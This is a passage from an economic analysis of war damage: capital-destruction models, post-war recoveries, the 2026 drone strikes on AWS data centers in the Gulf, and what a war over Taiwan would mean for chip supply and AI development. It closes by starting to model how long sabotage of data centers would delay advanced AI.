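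The capital stock in these countries falls by a little over 4%. In the Solow model, that would cut output by only about 1.4%, so most of the damage must have other causes. One is productivity, which drops sharply as soon as war begins. Federle and colleagues also find persistent declines in judicial independence, electoral fairness and media freedom.

Recovery looks weaker still in conflicts since 1946, most of them within states. In a chapter for the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) estimate that output falls by about 7% within five years of a conflict's start. If peace lasts, the country regains only about half of the loss in the first five years of peace. If fighting resumes within five years, as it does in about 40% of cases, output doesn't recover at all.

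Balima and colleagues find that employment recovers fairly well after a war, as soldiers take civilian jobs and refugees return, but capital grows no faster than in countries that had no war. In the Solow model it would grow faster, because scarce capital earns high returns and attracts unusually heavy investment. Balima and colleagues suspect that investors fear another round of fighting and that businesses can't borrow. When they simulate the destruction of capital alone, the damage tends to fade, as in Solow's model, but it lasts when they add uncertainty and a shortage of finance.

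The Solow model therefore seems roughly right about machines and buildings, but it leaves out much of what war damages. A permanent fall in productivity (A), whether from worse institutions or lost skills, lowers the economy's path of output by the same proportion, even if the economy replaces every machine.

### A war in an AK economy

One recent paper applies the AK model directly to war. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, sets the growth rate at

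g = s(1 − m)A(m) − δ − d.

Here, s is the savings rate, m is military spending as a share of output, δ is normal depreciation and d is the extra share of capital that war destroys each year. A little military spending raises productivity, A(m), because defense research produces useful inventions, but a lot of it lowers productivity.

Chakraborty simulates a war between two economies loosely modeled on the United States and Iran. American military spending rises from 3.5% to 7% of output, war destroys an extra 1% of American capital a year, and growth slows from 3.5% to 2.4%. Iranian military spending rises from 3% to 10% of output, war destroys an extra 3% of Iranian capital a year, and growth falls from −1.4% to −6.2%. If the American slowdown lasted ten years, output would end up about 10% lower than with peace, and in an AK model it would never catch up.

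These results are simulated, and Chakraborty chose the parameters without estimating them from data on either country. Most of the American slowdown comes from the assumed destruction of 1% of capital a year, and higher military spending adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The results also don't help to decide between the two models, because the slowdown is permanent as a result of the AK assumption. Chakraborty notes that in a Solow-type model, militarization would mainly affect the level of income rather than its long-run growth.

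### What survived the bombing

Countries that recovered quickly had more than money to build on. Japan's bombed cities kept most of their people and those people's skills. North Vietnam deliberately protected some of its skills. Teachers and pupils dispersed into small groups to avoid air strikes, and the government ran literacy campaigns throughout the war. Up to half a million people there also repaired roads, bridges and other infrastructure.

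Germany offers a rough test of how much institutions matter. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, who found that West German cities regained their populations much as Japanese ones had, while East German cities did not. The Allies had bombed cities in both parts of the country, which had very different economic systems after the war. The comparison is imperfect because people could also leave East Germany for the West.

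Money for rebuilding seems to matter in some places and not in others. Davis and Weinstein estimate that reconstruction subsidies contributed less than one percentage point to the growth of the worst-hit Japanese cities between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55% to 96%. In Vietnam, the state invested 50% more per person in the more heavily bombed provinces than in the others in 1985, and Miguel and Roland think this helped them catch up. Foreign aid was much larger in Bosnia and Herzegovina and in Rwanda. According to Balima and colleagues, it averaged about 20% of GDP a year in the first five years after their wars, and both economies grew quickly. They also find that aid does more for local recovery where governance has greatly improved.

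Laos fared worse than Vietnam. JPRI's *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of the American bombing still holds back growth in what remains one of the world's poorest countries. Unexploded bombs can prolong a war's damage because they keep farmers off their land and are expensive to clear. South Korea's long disaster had a different cause, a second war that began only five years after the first ended.

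None of these studies directly measures how much surviving knowledge contributed to recovery. Davis and Weinstein favor geography as an explanation, because bombing doesn't move a harbor or a river. Still, most of the evidence fits the idea that countries rebuild quickly when war mainly destroys objects, provided they also get a lasting peace and a way to pay for the work.

### Chips, models and people

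Even without a war, a company at the frontier of AI is always replacing its hardware, because newer chips make older ones uneconomic within a few years, though the older ones may still work.

Suppose a company doubles its compute every year and retires each chip after five years. A strike then destroys everything it has, but new chips keep arriving as planned and it finds somewhere to put them. The company has about half the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, about three quarters after two, and about nine tenths after three. After five years the gap is gone, because the company would have retired all the destroyed chips by then. It has still lost the money it spent on those chips and the work they would have done.

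This recovery requires a continuing supply of chips. A war that also destroyed the fabs would cut off that supply, and fabs take years to rebuild. A lack of power lines, transformers or cooling equipment could also delay recovery, since chips can't run without them.

Knowledge about AI is much easier to protect than hardware. A trained model is a file of numbers, and its owner can keep copies in several countries. Losing a building, such as one of the Amazon sites hit in the Gulf in 2026, needn't destroy any model that ran there. A half-finished training run can resume from its last saved state if a copy of that state exists elsewhere. The algorithms are recorded in published papers and code, and the people who work on them know them.

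Secrecy makes this knowledge easier to lose. A company or government that keeps its best model in one heavily guarded place to prevent theft might lose it in a single attack. Some knowledge exists only as practical experience, such as how to keep a fab running or rescue a failing training run, and a country can lose it when the people who have it die or emigrate. Killing a few hundred specialists would be far worse in itself than destroying a data center, and it might also do more lasting harm to a country's AI program.

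The comparison with past wars could also become less reassuring as AI takes over more work. In the Solow model, an economy that loses half its capital still produces 79% of its previous output because its workers survive. If AI systems did most of the work, an attack on data centers would destroy much of the labor force along with the capital. Capital's share of income would probably rise as well, moving the economy toward the middle column of the table. If machines did everything, including building more machines, output would be roughly proportional to the number of machines, as in the AK model.

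That would not necessarily make the loss enormous. The surviving models could run again as soon as chips were available, and an economy whose machines build one another might double in size in a few years or less. In an AK model, losing half the capital sets the economy back only by the time it takes to double. A heavily automated economy could therefore suffer much more than today's economy in the first year after an attack, but return to its prewar size sooner.

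### The limits of the historical record

Every recovery described here took place while most of the world was still functioning. Bombed districts could draw on undamaged ones, and ruined countries could buy machines, borrow money and send refugees abroad. Federle and colleagues find that countries that do not border the war site and have negligible trade with it are largely unaffected. A global war might leave few such countries to help the others.

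Hiroshima is poor evidence about nuclear war for the same reason. Atomic bombs hit only two of Japan's many cities, and help could come from outside. A war that destroyed hundreds of cities within days could wreck the supply of food, fuel and spare parts everywhere at once, and nuclear winter might ruin harvests in countries that weren't attacked. Studies of bombed districts can't show whether humanity could recover from such a collapse.

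The averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. In Nakamura and colleagues' model, even an ordinary national disaster leaves a real chance that consumption 20 to 25 years later will be less than half of what it would otherwise have been. And the historical data include no war that ended civilization, because such a war would have left no one to collect the data.

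## What did the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf cost?

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data center sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. These strikes are a closer guide than bombed cities to what happens when a war reaches data centers. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, so the damage hurt its customers as well as Amazon.

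### From fires to permanent losses

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, AWS reported that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati data centers and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the building's power, including its generators, according to 404 Media. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, from w.media, quotes a notice from the next day in which AWS said that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that another had come down close enough to a Bahraini site to damage it. Putting out the fires also caused water damage. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

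AWS divides each region into "availability zones", physically separate sites that can back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this guards against local failures such as a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, along with one in Bahrain, so customers who had used one damaged zone to back up another could lose both. AWS listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 more as affected, according to heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

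Bahrain initially suffered less than the UAE but ended up worse off. A second zone there failed on about March 23, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log by the AWS customer Alkira, though other reports put the failure in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles struck the Bahraini data center months later, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

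At the end of April, Amazon still expected to restore normal operations in Bahrain and the UAE within several months. On September 15, it said it could not restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the two notices. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and replacing damaged equipment, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

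The outage may have lasted as long as it did simply because repairs were difficult, but Amazon also had little reason to install expensive new machines where missiles might destroy them again. Balima and colleagues suspect that fear of renewed destruction also holds back investment after other wars.

### Machines, services and data

Neither Markovic nor Haranas reports any deaths at the sites, so the direct losses seem to have been property, interrupted services and data.

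Little information about the property is public, partly because AWS announced in March that it would update affected customers directly instead of posting notices, as EnterpriseAM reported. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to American regulators for the first quarter, gives a rough clue. AWS began the quarter with property and equipment worth $190.1 billion. It added $41.5 billion and subtracted $7.3 billion for depreciation, which should have left $224.3 billion, but the actual figure was $223.1 billion. That gap of about $1.2 billion would include any write-off for the Gulf, along with currency movements and ordinary retirements of old equipment. Amazon may have written off more later, once it knew that some sites were beyond repair.

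The cost of the interruption is clearer. AWS suspended billing in both regions and waived about $150 million in charges for March, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). If it continued at that rate until mid-September, the total would be just under $1 billion. That probably overstates Amazon's loss, because many of the customers who left the damaged regions moved to other AWS regions and paid for service there.

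For some customers the disruption was short. Dubai-based Careem moved its systems to another region overnight, according to daily.dev. AWS said in September that most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or copying data they could still reach. The $150 million leaves out what the outage cost these customers in staff time and lost business, which may well have exceeded what they saved on their bills.

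The lost data is a different kind of loss because nobody can buy it back. Markovic doesn't say how much was lost. Customers were responsible for their own remote backups, but TeleGeography notes that some organizations have to keep their data inside a particular country, where the same attack could reach every copy. A war can permanently destroy their records even when data centers on other continents have spare capacity.

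### Did the strikes scare investors away?

The UAE had been trying to become a world center for AI computing. In May 2025 it announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power when complete. The developer is G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity.

The Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. The strikes can't fully explain this, because nine months had already passed without a lease before the war began. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on the infrastructure.

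The effect on the campus's design is easier to trace to the war. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first phase of the project, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with a map purportedly showing its location. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after Iran's first attacks. They now expected to spread most of the project across the country instead of concentrating it on a single 26-square-kilometer site. They were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

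Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule. At Stargate UAE's price, 5 gigawatts would cost $150 billion. If protection added even 10%, that would be another $15 billion, probably much more than the value of what the drones destroyed. Spreading the chips out could also make it harder to use them all for one large training run, though it would matter much less for answering users' queries.

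Construction of the first phase continued. In December, Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that Khazna had begun testing the site before use and was preparing to build the next phase. The original plan was to have this capacity running in 2026, so any delay to the first phase looks short. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in the emirate of Ajman.

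OpenAI's other business in the Gulf was growing too. In November it signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi (Al-Monitor, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*, 2026). Under the main one, the state oil company will use OpenAI's AI agents, a much smaller commitment than renting a gigawatt of computing power within range of Iranian missiles. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). If they joined, Gulf money would still pay for AI, but much of the hardware might be somewhere safer.

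Other investors were more cautious. Tech Newsday reported in May that Pure Data Centre Group, a developer, had paused investment. If a project moves from the Gulf to Texas or Norway, the Gulf loses the project, but the world loses only the difference in cost and the time the move takes.

Insurance could turn the danger into a regular cost. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk. Tech Newsday treated the effect on insurance as an open question, and firm figures are hard to find. Suppose owners and insurers expect a 2% chance each year of losing all of Stargate UAE. The expected loss is then $600 million a year. If the cluster's equipment and buildings lasted five years on average, it would lose $6 billion a year in value anyway, and the war risk would add about a tenth to that. A cost of that size could decide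 a close choice between two countries, but it wouldn't ruin a project with good prospects.

### Compared with Amazon's other spending

Amazon expected to make about $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, or roughly $600 million a day, mostly in infrastructure such as data centers, chips and networking equipment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon raised its forecast to this level in the summer, months after the strikes, and that analysts had expected about $206 billion.

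The next table compares this spending with three estimates of loss. The last row is a deliberately high guess that assumes the attacks destroyed four 100-megawatt sites full of AI hardware as expensive as Stargate UAE's. The sites attacked were general cloud sites and probably held much cheaper equipment.

| Loss | Amount | Time Amazon takes to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| Charges waived for March | $150 million | 6 hours |
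| Charges waived until mid-September, at the same rate | just under $1 billion | 1.6 days |
| Four 100-megawatt sites full of AI hardware | $12 billion | 20 days |

Even the high guess for the loss is less than a third of what AWS added to its property and equipment in the quarter of the strikes.

Amazon's results show no sign that the strikes slowed its AI business. AWS's sales in that quarter were 28% higher than a year earlier, which Amazon (2026) called its fastest growth in 15 quarters. In April, Amazon agreed to supply the AI company Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips for training and running models (Fortune, 2026). Five gigawatts is more than 12 times the capacity in the table's last row.

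Sales and investment measure how much people use AI and what goes into it, which isn't quite the same as how fast it improves. AI companies also had more demand for computing power than they could meet, so replacing machines in the Gulf probably made others wait longer for theirs. But a loss of this size would set the industry back by days or weeks at most, too little to detect among the ordinary ups and downs of AI development. Almost all the damage from the strikes therefore belongs to L, the present loss, and the share of the future lost to delay is close to zero.

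### Why a larger campaign could be different

The damaged sites mattered to banks and other businesses in the Gulf, but companies did not train the leading AI models there. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 to provide general cloud services. The largest training centers are mostly in the United States, and Iran's attacks on the Gulf did not hit them or the chip fabs.

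Iran's aim also seems to have differed from that of a state trying to delay a rival's AI. It said it was punishing Amazon for helping the American military. To cause such a delay, an attacker would target the largest training clusters, and perhaps the power equipment and chip supplies needed to replace them. These targets would often be harder to reach. A data center in Iowa, for example, is thousands of kilometers from any hostile drone base. Attacking it could also start a much larger war.

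The costs of a bigger campaign would probably grow faster than the number of sites hit. AWS's customers could recover because working data centers in Europe, Asia and the United States had room for them. If an enemy disabled most of those too, the customers would have nowhere to go, and Amazon would be competing with every other damaged company for chips and transformers. Something similar happened on a small scale in the UAE, where losing one availability zone would only have inconvenienced well-prepared customers, but many of their backup plans failed when two were lost at once.

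## What would a war over Taiwan take from AI development?

Amazon could replace the machines it lost in the Gulf because the factories that make chips were still working. A war over Taiwan might leave nearly every data center in the world intact but stop the supply of new chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that Nvidia, AMD and most other leading AI chip companies design. It makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

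### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its share of the world foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). More than 90% of its capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025).

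Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, depends on what counts as advanced. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62%, based on 2024 production capacity. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* gives an older figure of 92% for chips below 10 nanometers (smaller numbers mean newer processes). The higher figure is probably the better guide for AI, because much of the advanced capacity elsewhere belongs to Intel and Samsung, which make few of the leading AI chips.

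An AI processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. TSMC joins the two with an advanced packaging technique called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In Nvidia's Rubin processor, CoWoS links two large AI chips to eight stacks of 12 memory chips, according to Parekh, in *AI*. The New York Times reported in June 2026 that TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging, according to the news agency CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026).

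This packaging is a tighter limit on AI than the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. In principle, AI companies could lose all of Taiwan's logic fabs and still find enough capacity elsewhere, if phone and computer makers gave up their share. But they would have almost nowhere to package the chips. They would also have to redesign the chips for another manufacturer's process, which can take a year or more. Much of the memory comes from South Korea, and a war would probably disrupt its ports.

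TSMC can't easily build up a reserve of packaging capacity either, because demand already exceeds supply. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that the company expected to package about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and planned to double that by 2028. (A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips.)

### What has moved abroad

The largest project outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC's plans there include six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, and in July 2026 it announced that it intended to build several more fabs. It started work on the fifth fab on December 4. President Trump said that day the total investment would reach $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters the figure was still $265 billion, according to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026).

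Only the first of these fabs was producing chips in mid-2026, and it couldn't finish an AI processor alone. The first wafers made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to Domino Theory. TrendForce (2025) reported that an American packaging plant might begin installing equipment at the end of 2027. TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). Until such plants are running at scale, a blockade of Taiwan could also prevent AI chips made in Arizona from being finished.

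TSMC's fabs in Japan and Germany would help AI even less. According to Patel and colleagues, the Japanese fab uses older 28- and 16-nanometer processes for things like camera sensors and cars, and the German one, still under construction in late 2025, will be similar. Intel and Samsung are better substitutes. Both had 2-nanometer products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But replacing TSMC's output would take far more than one such product.

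### Blockade

In a blockade, China would stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. The fabs would survive, but they couldn't ship chips or receive fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run down within weeks. Taiwan's electricity might fail sooner. Wccftech reports that the island has only about 11 days' worth of liquefied natural gas and that TSMC uses over 10% of its electricity.

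The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 Iran war was a much milder test of the same weakness. It cut off supplies of oil, gas and industrial chemicals, but Epoch AI concluded that a prolonged conflict probably wouldn't matter much to the worldwide buildout of compute unless it escalated dramatically. That conclusion offers little reassurance about a blockade of Taiwan, because while Hormuz was closed Taiwan could still look for other suppliers and export its chips. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) also treats the closure as a warning of something worse.

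Idle fabs might need months to resume exports after a blockade ended, according to Bloomberg Economics. The chips they would have made during the blockade would be lost, but the fabs and the people who run them would remain. The loss would mainly be a delay, roughly as long as the blockade plus the restart time.

### Destruction

An invasion could wreck the fabs even if neither side aimed at them. Bloomberg Economics notes that many of Taiwan's military targets are near economic centers, so some damage may be unavoidable. Cyberattacks could also cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire.

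In this case the world would lose Taiwan's chips and the means of making more. Owners could in principle replace the buildings and machines, and Intel, Samsung and the Arizona fabs could expand in the meantime, but all of them would want the same equipment at once. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It builds a few dozen a year, so even unlimited money couldn't quickly replace all of Taiwan's machines.

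### Capture

Even if China took the fabs undamaged, it couldn't run the most advanced ones for long without outside help. They depend on ASML's machines, which need regular service and spare parts, and on special materials from Japan and elsewhere. Washington seems very likely to extend its export controls to Taiwan after an invasion, since Bloomberg Economics notes that it might do so even if the island came under Chinese control peacefully.

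The captured fabs might keep producing until their stocks of parts and chemicals ran out. China could probably restart some of the older production lines, since its own industry makes more of the supplies they need. For everyone else, the initial loss would be the same as if bombs had destroyed the fabs.

Some of TSMC's lead also comes from the knowledge of a small number of engineers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, says that China might gain some expertise even if the fabs were in ruins, but would probably have great difficulty winning the engineers' cooperation or training replacements.

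Production could, however, recover faster if the fabs were captured than if they were destroyed. The expensive machines would still be there, so production might return within months or a few years if China and the fabs' foreign suppliers reached a deal. But the political obstacles to a deal might last much longer than it would take to rebuild destroyed fabs.

### How long does a leading fab take to build?

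TSMC decided to build its first Arizona fab in 2020. The fab was in early production by October 2024 but was still increasing output in July 2026, after five years of construction at the site (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second fab is behind schedule. TSMC had begun building it by December 2022 and expected it to start production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). But the company was not due to move in equipment until the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026), so chips are unlikely before 2027.

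TSMC could build faster in an emergency. Patel and colleagues say that American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, and a government facing a chip shortage could waive many of them. But suppliers would have to equip more projects at once than in peacetime, and TSMC might not be able to send experienced builders and engineers from Taiwan. A reasonable guess is that one replacement fab would take three to five years to reach full output. Replacing all of Taiwan's fabs would take considerably longer.

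Patel and colleagues say that restoring advanced logic production from zero would take "decades". That is a useful warning for a country that has lost the whole industry, but it's probably too pessimistic for the world after a war over Taiwan. The fabs in Arizona would still exist, and so would Intel's, perhaps Samsung's, and the foreign companies that supply the machines. Recovery would depend as much on how much expertise survived as on the number of surviving buildings.

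### What engineers know

A modern fab runs day and night, and a small fault can ruin a lot of work. In 2025, an outage at a gas supplier sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab and spoiled many of its wafers. Patel and colleagues cite a report that the fab's profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million from one quarter to the next. Engineers in Taiwan can deal with such problems quickly because most of TSMC's main suppliers have factories nearby, in what the company calls a "one-hour" ecosystem.

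TSMC struggled to reproduce its Taiwanese operations when it opened a fab in the state of Washington in the 1990s. The fab took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on identical products.

The Arizona fab's early yield, the proportion of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. But Patel and colleagues point out that engineers in Taiwan had spent more than two years perfecting the process before TSMC transferred it to Arizona. The Arizona fab was also making mostly small chips, which are easier to make without defects than Nvidia's very large ones.

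This success shows that people can pass on the knowledge while the original fabs and teachers are available, but not that Arizona could develop the next generation of chips without them. Haver Analytics observes that TSMC still keeps its leading-edge research, pilot production and much of its process knowledge in Taiwan. If a war killed many of the engineers or broke up their teams, written instructions wouldn't make up for the loss. If most of them survived and could move, a new industry would have a much better start, as Japan's bombed cities did when their people came back.

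### Chips already in data centers

Companies would lose the chips they had planned to add, but AI systems already running in Virginia or Beijing would not shut down. A chip that TSMC made in 2025 can keep training and running models without further help from Taiwan, provided it has electricity, cooling and occasional repairs.

That loss could still be large, because AI companies depend on rapid growth. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the world's compute doubles every year and chips last five years. If all new supply stopped, the world would still have about 97% of its existing compute a year later, but less than half of what it would have had otherwise. After three years it would have about 77% of the prewar amount, and a tenth of what it would have had without the war.

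| Years without new chips | Compute compared with before the war | Compute compared with what was planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 10% |

The example is too pessimistic in two ways. Supply wouldn't fall to zero, because Intel, Samsung and Chinese companies would still make some AI chips. Owners would also keep using old chips that still worked, since even slow chips are valuable when new ones are scarce.

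Companies could also move chips from answering users' questions to research, though this would annoy their customers. Researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so a shortfall in chips wouldn't delay advanced AI by an equal amount.

A war might also make AI development harder to fund. Much of the recent growth in compute relies on investors who expect AI to become far more profitable. Bloomberg Economics warns that losing Taiwan's fabs could bring a stock market crash and a slump in investment. If it did, AI companies might have trouble paying for new data centers even after chip supplies recovered.

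### The cost to the world economy

In the most detailed recent analysis, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would reduce world output by about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, in its first year. This total combines the effects of missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. A year-long blockade without a war would reduce world output by an estimated 5.3%.

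Vision of Humanity gives a much lower estimate for a blockade, 2.8% of world output or $2.7 trillion. It expects China and Taiwan to bear $1.6 trillion of that, whereas Bloomberg Economics expects more of the damage to fall on the rest of the world.

| Fall in output in the first year | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, Bloomberg Economics | 9.6% | 40% | 11% | 6.6% |
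| Blockade, Bloomberg Economics | 5.3% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Blockade, Vision of Humanity | 2.8% | nearly 40% | about 7% | – |

The higher estimates depend heavily on how easily factories can do without Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that production falls in line with the supply of chips, so a factory with 40% of its usual chips makes 40% of its usual goods. Under this assumption, the output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75% in the war scenario. The damage would be smaller if manufacturers had stockpiles or could redesign their products. If a few missing chips stopped production in every industry that needs them, the damage would exceed 15% of world output.

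Other assumptions push the estimate down. It leaves out shortages of critical minerals and magnets, for which the United States relies on China. Its trade figures date from 2022, before most of the AI boom. Bloomberg Economics had already put the cost at about $10 trillion in January 2024, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The stakes have probably grown since then by more than the difference between the two estimates.

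Rhodium Group's numbers are hard to compare with the others because they measure the business that a blockade would put at risk, not lost GDP. Its total of "well over two trillion dollars" includes as much as $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that use Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan, and over $270 billion of China's trade with the rest of the world. Companies might recover some of the revenue by finding other suppliers, but knock-on effects could make the true loss greater.

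Rhodium Group also left out sanctions and fighting. In 2023 it estimated the cost of sanctions with the Atlantic Council, and Magnier reports that full G7 sanctions on China would cost the world economy $3 trillion. Adding this to the first figure would count some trade twice.

Panic is harder to model. *Scared Strait* describes exercises in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, asked investors and multinational companies how they would behave in a Taiwan crisis. Businesses that expected the worst could pull out before any government required them to.

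Even so, the estimates help to separate the loss of money from the loss of time. Bloomberg Economics' estimated loss from one year of war is 40 times what TSMC plans to spend on its entire Arizona site. The world could easily afford to rebuild the fabs, but the years spent rebuilding them would be lost.

Those years of delay might do more damage than all the losses in the GDP estimates. If output is a rough measure of value, losing 9.6% of a year's output equals losing 35 days of present world output. In the earlier example of a thousandfold richer future, discounted at 5% a year, a one-month delay loses the equivalent of about 30 years of present output. But if AI adds only 1.25% to output, the war's ordinary economic damage is about seven times as large as the loss from a three-year delay.

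### Who would lose most

None of these estimates includes deaths, and an invasion of Taiwan, which has 23 million people, could kill a great many. Bloomberg Economics assumes, based on other modern wars, that Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%.

Among other countries, the largest losses would be close to the fighting. In the same war scenario, output falls by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, compared with 10.9% in the European Union. Rhodium Group expects that China would also stop much of its foreign lending, which would hurt poor countries far from Taiwan, such as Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos, that have relied on it to refinance their debts.

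In AI, American companies would lose the most future compute because they design most of the leading AI chips and have the most ambitious plans to buy them. They would still keep their lead for some time because they would start with the most installed compute. China would lose less because American export controls already limit its access to the best chips and have pushed it to make more of its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less than Taiwan's.

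This weakens the common argument that TSMC helps keep the peace. Taiwanese people sometimes call the company a "silicon shield", on the theory that nobody would risk destroying factories that the whole world needs. China does need Taiwan's chips for its electronics and car industries, and an 11% fall in output would be severe. But a Chinese government that feared falling behind in AI might see the loss of TSMC as a greater setback for the United States than for itself. TSMC deters China most when China cares more about its own growth than about its position relative to the United States.

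The economic estimates also assume that the war stays limited. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither the United States nor China attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons, but it warns that the risk of escalation would be significant. Fox News reports that a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which ran 26 war games, found that even a blockade could escalate quickly. A war over Taiwan could at first deprive the world of some factories and a few years of progress in AI, and then draw two nuclear powers into a conflict that neither had planned to fight.

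## How long would a campaign against a country's data centers delay advanced AI?

A state that wanted to stop a rival from building superintelligence would probably have to hit dozens of sites, far more than Iran did in the Gulf. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter one another by threatening such sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect great powers to use cyberattacks or even physical strikes, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS.

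This threat can restrain a state only if sabotage would greatly delay its AI development. In a quantitative model from 2026, destroying compute delays advanced AI by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. At a 5% discount rate, a delay of one to five years would lose between 5% and 22% of AI's gains. Without discounting, it would lose at most about 0.05% in the earlier example of a 10,000-year future.

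### How the model turns destroyed chips into lost time

The calculation starts with the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI with certain abilities. Effective compute is the physical computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles with no new chips.

The strike model takes two endpoints from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research and make human researchers obsolete. The other is superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

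In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold each year through 2027, because each year chips become about 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers make about 1.65 times as many. The strike model divides this stock between countries. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of an attack, on the assumption that tighter controls will reduce imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

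The third part covers algorithms. In the AI Futures Model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. AI gradually takes over this work, first the coding and later what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding helps less and less as a project runs short of compute for its experiments, but better taste lets the project learn more from each one.

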